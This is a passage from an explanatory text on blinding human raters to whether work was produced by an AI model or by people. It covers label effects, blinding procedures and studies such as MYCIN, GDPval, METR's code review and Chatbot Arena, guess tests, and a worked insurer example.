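0.82*f* − 0.04(1 − *f*).

The label lowers the machine's average score by 0.39 points when half of the comments are fallacious, as in the experiment, and by about 0.05 points when one in ten is. A company that measured the effect on the first batch and added 0.39 points to the machine's score on the second would overrate the machine by about a third of a point. It would make this mistake just when it wanted to measure how much the machine had improved between the two batches. If the task, the raters or the wording of the label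 changed, the correction could be wrong by a different amount or have the wrong sign.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points also can't restore distinctions that the raters never made. Without a label, the average ratings of sound and fallacious comments differed by 1.47 points. Under the human label, they differed by only 0.42. Subtracting the same amount from every rating under that label would leave the difference at 0.42, so the company would still have trouble telling good work from bad.

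A label effect also differs from accepting a machine's errors, which reviewers can do without knowing that a machine was involved. In the abstract experiment, participants who did not know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones. If the abstracts had contained errors that were hard to spot, these participants would probably have left some in. Removing the source label would not have helped, because they had not seen one.

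## How to blind reviewers to the source of an output

Nobody can reliably subtract the effect of a source label from ratings afterwards, so the alternative is to hide the source from raters. Removing a name from a document is easy, but raters can also work out who made it from the file's properties, the document's length, its place in the pile or habits of phrasing. It's best to deal with these clues before the first rating, because a rater can't forget one after noticing it.

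### A program's prescriptions among the doctors'

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The results of an early test on blood infections were encouraging but hard to interpret. The specialists who judged the program disagreed about the best treatment, and they might have been biased because the test was not blinded.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used a blinded design to test the program on meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases, so nobody could choose cases to suit it. The program and eight people at Stanford, ranging from faculty specialists to a medical student, prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

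Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, which they received in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were or that one was a computer program. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then classified each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
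|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

Yu and colleagues wrote that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers. It led by two out of 80 on total ratings, and it tied with the treatment the patients had received on the number of cases in which most specialists approved of the prescription. With only ten cases, this is good evidence that the program prescribed about as well as specialists, but weak evidence that it was better.

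Blinding did not resolve the disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the specialists. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Prescriptions are unusually easy to blind because a list of drugs leaves little room for personal style. Hiding a machine's involvement altogether is harder now than in 1979, because few raters today would assume that people wrote everything they are rating.

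### Seven steps

A modern evaluation takes more steps, and skipping any of them can let raters or analysts learn the source or be influenced by it.

1. **Decide what to hide.** This may be whether a person or a machine did the work, which model it was, which experimental condition produced it, or what the developer hopes to find. Raters who don't know which answers come from a new model may still look for improvement if they know that the developer expects some.
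2. **Remove names and metadata.** Otherwise raters may find the source in a file name, an author field or a signature.
3. **Equalise length and format where these are not part of quality.** If one source always writes three pages and the other always writes five, raters can sort the work without reading it.
4. **Randomise the order and the assignment to raters.** If the two sources simply alternate, a rater who identifies one item has identified them all. If one source gets the more lenient raters, its scores will be too high even when nobody recognises it.
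5. **Give the key to someone who neither rates nor analyses.** The key is the list that links each item's code to its source. A rater who holds it is not blind, and an analyst who holds it may be quicker to question ratings that go the wrong way.
6. **Record all ratings before revealing any source.** Otherwise raters can adjust their scores to fit what they have learned.
7. **Add a guess test.** Without one, the evaluator won't know whether the raters had worked out the sources anyway.

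### Names and other traces

OpenAI's researchers only partly carried out the second step in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well AI models do professional work in 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. For the 220 tasks in the main comparison, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

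The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the contents unchanged. They acknowledge that experts may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A text search would have found Grok's name, but hiding the other habits would have meant rewriting the work. We can't tell from the published win rates how much these clues affected the experts' choices.

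Leftover files can also give away the source. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had people review computer code for its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). AI systems had left debugging files in some of their work, which METR removed so that reviewers would not penalise the systems for files nobody had told them to delete. This also removed a clue to the source. For the first few pieces of code, METR had left the files in and told reviewers to ignore them. That is a poor substitute for removing them, because a reviewer can ignore a file when scoring and still infer who left it there.

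When the judge is a model, software can do more of the blinding. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, reused the GDPval tasks with the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge. The same program extracted the content of both the AI's and the professional's work and hid who had made each. The study also balanced which came first.

A model judge may still recognise a familiar style, especially its own. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5, and it agreed less with human experts when grading work by strong OpenAI models. They connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. The lower agreement could also be partly because strong models' work is closer in quality to the professionals', which makes the comparisons harder for any grader.

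### Giving everything the same style

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, went much further than removing names. They recruited 49 language technology researchers, who each wrote a proposal for a new project. For each proposal, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. The study also included 49 AI proposals that Si picked by hand from the system's output, some of which the system had also chosen.

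People and AI wrote their proposals using the same template, with fields such as the problem, the proposed method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

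Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing the source. Each received a random selection from the topics they had chosen, including at least one human proposal and one from the AI. Nobody reviewed a proposal from their own institution, where they might have heard about the idea. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference was not significant.

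After the rewriting, the AI's proposals still averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The difference could have hinted at the source or made an ordinary idea look more developed. The extra words did not always add useful detail, since reviewers often complained that the AI's proposals were vague about how to carry out the work. Cutting every proposal to 900 words would have created a new problem, because someone would have had to decide which parts of each idea mattered.

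### When style is part of the work

A common objection to standardising style is that it changes what reviewers are judging. A language model that rewrites both sides will probably alter the human text more, since the AI text already reads like a model's writing. A researcher's dry remark about why an experiment might fail could become a bland sentence about limitations. Reviewers would then be comparing the AI's idea with a model's paraphrase of the researcher's idea.

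How much this objection matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A funding committee choosing between ideas can reasonably ignore the prose, but a client who will receive the finished slides cares how they look. GDPval shows that appearance can affect how models rank. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. If Patwardhan and colleagues had given every piece of work the same layout, they would have removed much of Claude's advantage along with the clues to its identity.

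An evaluator who is unsure can have one group of raters score the originals and another score the standardised texts. The groups are separate because anyone who had read a report's original would recognise the rewritten version. The scores below, out of 5, are invented.

| Version | Model's reports | People's reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Standardised | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

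Here 0.3 points of the model's lead depend on presentation. The model may present its reports better, in which case readers of the originals will benefit and 0.5 is the relevant figure. The raters may instead have recognised the model from its presentation and scored it higher for that reason, in which case 0.2 is closer to the truth. Scores on the two versions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a guess test on the originals would help.

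The method also depends on accurate rewriting. If the language model dropped an important warning from some of the human reports, the standardised scores would be wrong too. Someone should compare the two versions of each report for missing or added content, preferably without knowing the report's source. Scoring both versions doubles the number of ratings, so an evaluator with a small budget might standardise only a random sample.

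### The order in which reviewers see the work

METR's reviewers had to judge several attempts at the same problem. They were four maintainers from three well-known open-source projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed automated tests, and 47 written by people. METR told them only that people had written some of the changes, not which ones.

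METR sent out the changes in waves, with each problem appearing at most once per wave, so that no maintainer saw two solutions to it together. It then checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing the same problem several times. Acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, which could easily be due to chance. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9, so a moderate effect is still possible.

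The human changes also gave METR a baseline for the AI. The projects had already accepted all 47 of them, yet the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent when they reviewed them without knowing this. An AI system with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would therefore be doing half as well as the human baseline, rather than a third as well as a perfect score.

After this adjustment, the AI systems' acceptance rates averaged about 24 points below their automated test scores, compared with 35 points without it. If METR had asked the maintainers to review only AI code, it might have blamed the AI for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing.

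The maintainers may still have identified the source of some changes, and METR does not claim otherwise. AI code often contains recognisable mistakes and habits, and a maintainer might remember a human change that had gone into the project. Memory can't have decided every judgement of the human changes, though, because the maintainers rejected about a third of those their own projects had accepted. Blinding also could not correct for the human programmers usually being able to revise their work after feedback, while the AI systems had one attempt, so METR warns against comparing the two directly.

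### Anonymous voting by the public

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where anyone can compare two models blind. A visitor types a question, receives an answer from each model and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

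Chiang and colleagues could not remove clues to a model's identity from its answers in advance, because visitors wrote the questions and saw the answers immediately. A visitor could ask a model its name. They used a keyword search to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or a company, but the search could not catch conversations in which a visitor recognised the model by its style.

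Each vote says only which of two answers one person preferred, so the site needs a way to turn votes into a ranking. It gives each model a score and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent. The organisers choose the scores that best fit all the votes, which allows them to rank two models that have rarely met.

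Revealing the models' names after each vote keeps that vote blind but may weaken the blinding of later ones, because regular visitors learn what each model sounds like. Some visitors do seem to return regularly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found 24,508 voter identifiers, based on internet addresses, that appeared over at least a month. An evaluator with a fixed group of raters can avoid the problem by revealing nothing until everyone has finished.

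Chen and colleagues also found that voters' standards changed over time. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

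A company that rated its staff's reports in January and a model's reports in July could therefore mistake rising standards for a difference in quality, even if the raters were completely blind to the source. At the rate on Chatbot Arena, six months would add about 10 points to the share of unacceptable verdicts. Having raters score reports from both sources in the same weeks prevents this. If that is impossible, the company can have the July raters rescore some of the January reports and measure the shift. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction that estimated the drift from votes on other unchanged models. It reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

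Side-by-side comparison is less sensitive to such drift, but it shows only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough to use. It also lets the rater compare styles directly, which may make the source easier to guess than when reading one piece at a time.

### Keeping the source from everyone who could affect the result

The expectations of the people who carry out an idea can also affect how it is rated. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 by people and 24 by AI. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the results. Neither group knew where the ideas came from. A researcher who knew an AI had suggested the project might have given up on it sooner, and reviewers would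 have taken the poor result as a fault in the idea.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on both measures, and the AI's original lead disappeared. Reviewers had also been blinded the first time, so labels probably didn't cause that lead. The reviewers had overestimated how well the AI's ideas would work. Blinding can stop reviewers from judging an idea by its author, but it doesn't help them predict how an experiment will turn out.

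Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. The difference could be chance, or the AI ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers thought researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully, which makes it less likely that the AI ideas scored lower because researchers neglected them.

One researcher found the assigned idea too vague to carry out without inventing much of the method, and Si and colleagues dropped that project. Leaving out a bad idea raises the average for whichever side it came from, so this decision is best made by someone who doesn't know the source. Checking the material raises a similar concern. In the 2024 study, Si verified that the rewriting had preserved the human ideas and also picked one set of AI ideas. The paper states that Si had expected the AI to do better, while the other two authors had expected no difference.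 Nothing suggests that this affected the check, but a colleague with no stake in the result could have done it.

### Sixty reports by a model and sixty by people

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a model writes better damage reports than its surveyors. For each of 60 claims, a surveyor and the model write separate reports from the same photographs and notes. Twelve raters each judge 30 reports, which gives three ratings per report and 360 in all.

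A coordinator who has no other role in the study removes names, saves all reports in the same format and gives each a random code. The insurer requires a two-page report from everyone, so the reports are already similar in length. The coordinator then divides the claims at random into four groups of 15, and the raters into four teams of three who work separately.

| Claims | Raters of the model's reports | Raters of the surveyors' reports |
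|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 16–30 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 31–45 | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |
| 46–60 | 10, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3 |

Each rater gets 15 reports by the model and 15 by surveyors, in a separately randomized order, and never sees both reports on the same claim. An unusually harsh team lowers the model's scores on one group of claims and the surveyors' scores on another. These effects cancel out in the overall comparison if the team is equally harsh to both.

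The rating form asks for evidence before it asks for a score, so that raters have to open the photographs and notes.

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Report code | For example, K47 |
| Statements that the photographs or notes contradict or don't support | List, with the place in the file |
| Important damage that the report leaves out | List |
| Accuracy, completeness and clarity | 1 to 5 for each |
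| Overall quality | 1 to 5 |
| Would you send this report to the customer? | Yes, after corrections, or no |
| Who wrote it? | Surveyor, model or can't tell, with the reason |

The last question appears only after a rater has submitted all 30 ratings and the software has locked them. Asking it after each report would encourage raters to look for clues in the next one.

The coordinator gives the analyst the scores with the sources labeled only X and Y. The analyst decides how to handle missing ratings and unusable reports, records these decisions and runs the comparison. The coordinator reveals which source was which only after the analyst has finished these steps.

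For each claim, the analyst averages the three overall scores for each report and subtracts one average from the other. If *D* is the mean of these 60 differences and *s* is their standard deviation, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

*D* ± 2*s*/√60.

Suppose *s* is 0.9, the model's reports average 3.9 and the surveyors' reports average 3.6, so *D* is 0.3. The interval then runs from about 0.07 to 0.53. The insurer has reasonable evidence that raters prefer the model's reports, but the advantage could be too small to matter.

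The calculation uses 60 claims, not 360 ratings, because three people who like the same report provide evidence about only one report. This choice can change a conclusion. In the follow-up study of research ideas, Si and colleagues found that the completed human projects scored significantly higher overall when they counted all 181 reviews as separate evidence, but the difference was no longer significant when they averaged each project's reviews and compared the 43 projects.

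The insurer should also check whether the result depends on a few raters. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues checked this by comparing each reviewer's average score for AI ideas with their average for human ideas. The insurer can calculate this difference for each of its 12 raters, and the differences will again average 0.3 if nobody has skipped a report. If ten raters see almost no difference and two strongly prefer the model, the insurer should find out what those two liked before it replaces any surveyors.

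## Whether blinding works and how it fails

Hiding who wrote each report from the raters made a lot of work for the insurer's coordinator. Whether it was worth doing depends on how much knowing the writer would have changed the raters' scores. The best direct evidence comes from medicine, where some trials have had blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients.

### The same patients judged twice

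*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 randomised trials with usable results and a total of 4,391 patients. Assessors judged yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed, and the unblinded assessors knew which treatment each patient had received. Most outcomes required some personal judgement.

The researchers calculated each trial's *odds ratio* twice, once from the blinded assessors' judgements and once from the unblinded assessors'. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration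 of 36 per cent.

An exaggeration of this size requires very few misjudged patients, as an invented trial shows.

| Assessors | Failures among 100 treated patients | Failures among 100 control patients | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 15 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Unblinded | 10 | 20 | 0.44 |

The second odds ratio is 0.63 times the first, although the assessors disagree about only five patients in 200. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of patients would have removed the difference. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78 per cent of patients, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that source labels are harmless just because raters usually give the same verdict with and without them.

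Unblinded assessors recorded 18 per cent fewer failures than blinded assessors among control patients and 35 per cent fewer among treated patients. However, in one trial that compared an oral drug with an intravenous version, they strongly favoured the intravenous control over the new oral treatment.

Because the bias varied so much, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advised against using their average to correct other trials. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review, states that no analysis can reliably correct such bias once it has entered a trial.

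Hróbjartsson's group published a similar review in 2013 of 16 trials in which assessors scored patients on a scale. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34, so the benefit looked about two-thirds larger to assessors who knew the treatment.

### Blinded trials compared with unblinded trials

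A much larger study, known as MetaBLIND, found no average effect of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same medical questions, covering 1,153 trials in all. In the 397 trials where assessors judged subjective outcomes, the odds ratios from trials with unblinded assessors were 1.01 times those from trials with blinded assessors (95 per cent interval 0.86 to 1.18). There was no clear sign that effects were more exaggerated for the most subjective outcomes.

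Results differ by method in other reviews too. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) gives a ratio of 1.01 from four studies that compared different trials. It also covers three reviews in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same subjective outcomes, and reports exaggeration in all three. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024), which also compared different trials, found a ratio of 1.01 for subjective harms.

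Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) pooled the two kinds of comparison separately in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors overestimate effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reported only moderate certainty about comparisons within trials and low certainty about those between trials. The two reviews probably draw on much of the same research, so they do not independently confirm each other.

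### Why the two methods disagree

Two assessors who judge the same patients differ mainly in what they know, but they usually differ in other ways too. One may be a nurse and the other a doctor, or one may see the wound and the other a photograph. All 21 trials had at least one possible difference of this kind.

Separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. Suppose a dressing works less well on older patients, and the unblinded trial happens to have more of them. Its assessors' optimism could raise the apparent benefit to the level found in the blinded trial, so comparing the two would show no effect of blinding. Over hundreds of trials, these chance differences should roughly cancel out, but they make the estimate of blinding's average effect less precise.

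Errors in classifying the trials would also make the effect look smaller. Moustgaard's team often had to infer from the publication whether a trial's assessors were blinded, and counted unclear cases as unblinded. If some of the unclear trials did use blinded assessors, the blinded and unblinded groups were more alike than they appeared.

Blinded trials also tend to be better designed in other ways, but this doesn't easily explain the null result. Other design flaws can exaggerate a treatment's benefit, so Moustgaard and colleagues expected such differences to make blinding look more important than it is.

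Trials that use both kinds of assessor may also be unusual. Researchers might pay for a second assessor because they already suspect bias, in which case 36 per cent would overstate the exaggeration in an ordinary unblinded trial. The intervals around the two estimates also overlap, with both including ratios from 0.86 to 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4 to 14 per cent would fit either estimate.

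The comparisons within trials hold the patients constant, so they are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's judgement, though weaker evidence of how much it affects a typical trial. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that researchers keep blinding trials while others try to replicate the result.

### From patients to machine output

The 36 per cent figure does not apply to ratings of machine output. Medical assessors often hope a new treatment works, while someone rating a model's reports may hope the model fails or may work for the company that built it. Patients who know their treatment can also influence an assessor by describing their symptoms differently, whereas a report stays the same whoever reads it.

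The design of the within-trial studies carries over much better. An evaluator can give the same reports to raters who know the sources and to others who don't, then check whether the gap between model and human scores differs between the two groups. The label experiments with stories and news comments are close to this design and are more relevant to AI than the medical trials. They show that a source label can change a rating substantially, so MetaBLIND's finding of no average effect is a poor reason to leave the labels on.

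### How raters identify the source

Hiding the label works only if the work itself doesn't reveal its source. Hróbjartsson's group excluded trials in which blinding had clearly failed, for example when an X-ray showed ceramic material from the new treatment. Machine output can contain equally clear evidence of its source, and some of it is harder to remove than the names and file properties that a coordinator clears before review.

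- **Style:** A rater may recognise favourite words, a uniform tone or a habit of ending with an offer of more help.
- **Formatting:** Headings, bullet points and bold text can reveal a model even when its sentences do not.
- **Typical errors:** An invented reference suggests a model, while a misspelt name suggests a person. The evaluator can't correct these mistakes without changing the quality of the work.
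- **Speed:** In a live conversation, a reply of 800 words after three seconds did not come from a person typing. Delaying every reply by a similar time would hide this.
- **Quality:** If one source is consistently much better, raters may learn to identify it by its merit alone.

Only some of these clues come from defects in the procedure. When a model is clearly better or worse than people, raters in a sound evaluation will see the difference and may correctly infer which outputs it wrote.

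### How well readers spot AI work

Most people can barely distinguish AI work from human work, at least when someone has chosen difficult examples. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The organiser had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The paper also cites a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing whether images, audio and text came from people or machines.

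Familiarity with AI art helped a little. Respondents who regularly generated or critiqued it got 65 per cent of the pictures right, while those with almost no experience of it got 58 per cent right.

Experienced readers can do far better with text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to classify 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training, and the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise altered some of the AI articles to avoid detection.

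One reader will usually be less accurate than a majority vote of five. If each reader made mistakes independently on 7 per cent of articles, the majority would be wrong on only about one in 300. Real readers probably make some of the same mistakes, so this doesn't give their actual accuracy, but it shows that individual readers could have been well short of perfect. The articles also came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may have different habits, which readers would have to learn.

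The result is still a problem for evaluators because professionals who rate AI work increasingly use language models themselves. The best-qualified raters may therefore also be the hardest to blind. Excluding them might preserve blinding but leave the ratings to people who know less about the job.

It seems to conflict with the small test by Si and colleagues, in which experts could not tell rewritten AI proposals from rewritten human ones. But Si's team rewrote both the human and the AI text, which removes much of the contrast between them. When only the AI text is paraphrased, it is still compared with natural human writing.

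### Scoring a guess test

The overall percentage of correct guesses can hide a strong tendency to give one answer. If half the reports are human and half are AI, raters who call every report human will score 50 per cent, the same as random guessing would give on average.

*Bang's blinding index*, a measure used in clinical trials, avoids this by scoring each arm separately. Here an arm means all the items from one source. The index is

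index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses,

where "all responses" includes "don't know". Suppose raters give 100 responses about the AI's reports, of which 60 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 are unsure. The index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40.

A score of 1 means every guess was correct, −1 means every guess was wrong, and 0 means correct and wrong guesses were equal in number, as they would be on average if raters guessed at random. If the 100 responses are independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the raters almost certainly did better than chance.

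Different kinds of raters can get the same score. Forty correct guesses, none wrong and 60 "don't know" responses also give 0.40. These raters may have recognised 40 reports with certainty and had no idea about the rest, so the evaluator should look for a clue that those 40 share. It's therefore better to report all three counts along with the index.

### How much bias a leaky blind leaves

A partly broken blind doesn't necessarily ruin a comparison. The damage depends on how differently raters perceive the two sources and on how much their beliefs affect the score:

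leftover bias = (*a* − *h*) × *c*,

where *a* is the share of AI items that raters take for AI, *h* is the share of human items they take for AI, and *c* is the number of points an item loses when a rater believes that AI made it.

If *a* is 60 per cent, *h* is 20 per cent and *c* is half a point, AI items lose an average of 0.3 points and human items lose 0.1, so the comparison is biased against the AI by 0.2 points. With truthful labels that everyone believed, the bias would have been the full half point, so even this weak blind removed 60 per cent of it.

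If the insurer's raters had behaved this way, the model's measured lead of 0.3 points would understate a true lead of 0.5. But the insurer would have to know the penalty, *c*, to make that correction, and the guess test doesn't measure it. A penalty of a quarter of a point would give a bias of 0.1, and a penalty of a full point would give 0.4. The formula also applies the same penalty to good and bad work, which was not true of the news comments. The formula is more useful for checking whether a plausible bias could reverse the result than for adjusting the scores.

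### Poems that readers liked

The formula assumes that raters first form a belief about the source and then adjust their score. They may instead score the work first and use the score to guess the source.

Porter and Machery's experiment shows how hard it is to tell human poems from AI ones. Participants read five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. In one group, 230 people rated each poem on measures such as beauty and overall quality, then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that only 47.3 per cent of the guesses were correct.

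| Poems | Average rating of how good they were, out of 7 | Judged human | Judged AI | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI | 5.30 | 61% | 39% | −0.22 |
| By people | 4.18 | 55% | 45% | +0.10 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages judged human, since participants had to choose either human or AI. A guess test would suggest that blinding worked, because readers judged the AI's poems to be human slightly more often than they did the human poems.

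Yet readers' ratings and guesses were closely linked. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge a poem human for each extra point they gave it, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. The link was almost equally strong for AI and human poems. In the picture test, too, people were 22 points more likely to judge a picture human when it was their favourite.

Readers may have enjoyed a poem more because they suspected that a person had written it. This is possible because, in two other groups in Porter and Machery's experiment, readers told that the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher than readers told that they were by an AI program. Readers told nothing showed a similar difference, rating poems they believed were by a person 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were by AI.

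Or readers may have enjoyed the poem first and concluded that only a person could have written it. Some explained their guesses this way. In a separate experiment by Porter and Machery, only 8.5 per cent of explanations mentioned merits such as beauty or emotion, but 90 per cent of those explanations accompanied a "human" verdict.

Recording the rating before the guess about the source does not show which influenced the other, because readers could have formed a suspicion about the source while reading. The consent page had already told them that the study concerned perceptions of authorship. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chamberlain and others in which 65 people rated images either before or after guessing their source. The order did not change the link between the two answers.

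Even if beliefs about authorship affected ratings as strongly as the labels did, they could not explain why the AI poems scored higher. Readers thought 39 per cent of the AI poems and 45 per cent of the human poems were by AI, so the remaining bias would favour the AI poems by only about (0.45 − 0.39) × 0.81 = 0.05 points, out of a lead of 1.12.

### When a correct guess does not mean a broken blind

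A similar habit could make a successful blind appear to have failed. Suppose raters find no clues to the source, score the insurer's reports on merit alone, and then assume that anything they scored below 3 came from the model. If 60 per cent of the model's reports and 20 per cent of the surveyors' reports fall below 3, the guess test will produce exactly the shares in the earlier calculation. The leftover bias is zero, though, because the raters scored the reports before guessing the source. Adding 0.2 points to the model's average would raise it only because the model's reports were worse.

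Asking raters why they guessed each source helps a little. An answer like "it uses the same opening as the others" suggests that the rater recognised a style, while "it missed half the damage" suggests that the rater inferred the source from quality. People often can't fully explain how they reached a judgement, though, so the evaluator should treat these reasons as clues.

A better test is to give new raters some of the same reports with randomly assigned source labels and measure how much the labels change their ratings. If the labels make little difference, correct guesses about the source in the main evaluation matter less.

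A separate group could also try to guess the source from short passages that show the style but reveal little about the quality of the whole report. If they succeed, the style gives away the source, and that is worth fixing. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that reviewers can't identify the source, because the full reports contain more clues.

### What source blinding leaves in place

Blinding reviewers to the source, even perfectly, does not make errors easier to find. In Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment, people caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they had to apply the emissions rules to find. Three raters working independently, each with that chance of catching an error, would all miss it 33 per cent of the time (0.69³). Raters with the same gap in their knowledge would all miss it more often.

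Persuasive writing can mislead raters even when they don't know its source. A false explanation of water damage sounds just as confident without the model's name on it. If one source writes more convincingly than the other, blinded raters may give it higher scores for accuracy as well as style, and only a check against the photographs would show whether the higher accuracy scores were deserved.

Blinding also doesn't prevent fatigue. Presenting the reports in random order spreads the effects of fatigue fairly evenly between the two sources. But tired raters are worse at telling good reports from bad ones, which can hide a real difference between the sources.

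Rare failures may not appear in the evaluation at all. If the model makes a serious error in one report out of 200, the chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26.

About three in four such evaluations would therefore include no serious errors, however well the coordinator hid the sources. When errors are this rare, raters are also more likely to overlook the ones that do appear.

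### When the source is useful evidence

Hiding the source can also take away information that a reviewer needs. Different sources make different mistakes, so a reviewer who knows where a report came from can better judge where to look for them.

Suppose 80 per cent of the model's errors are in its quotations from the insurance policy and the rest are in its measurements, while the surveyors' errors are split the other way round. A reviewer has time to check only one of these parts, but catches every error in it. A reviewer who knows the source can check the model's quotations and the surveyors' measurements, and so catch 80 per cent of the errors. A blinded reviewer who always checks the quotations catches 80 per cent of the model's errors but only 20 per cent of the surveyors', or 50 per cent overall if both sources make the same number of errors.

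The blinded check is also biased against the model. The reviewer would find four times as many errors in its reports as in the surveyors', even if both sets contained the same number. Hiding the source prevents a reviewer from deliberately searching one side's reports harder, but a check can still catch more of one side's mistakes than the other's. A fair comparison would require reviewers to check both the quotations and the measurements in every report, which takes longer.

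Hiding that AI wrote something does not always make readers less careful. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers who saw no source label judged the fallacious comments about as strictly as those who saw the AI label. But those comments contained everything a reader needed to judge the logic, so readers who saw the AI label had no particular document or calculation to check.

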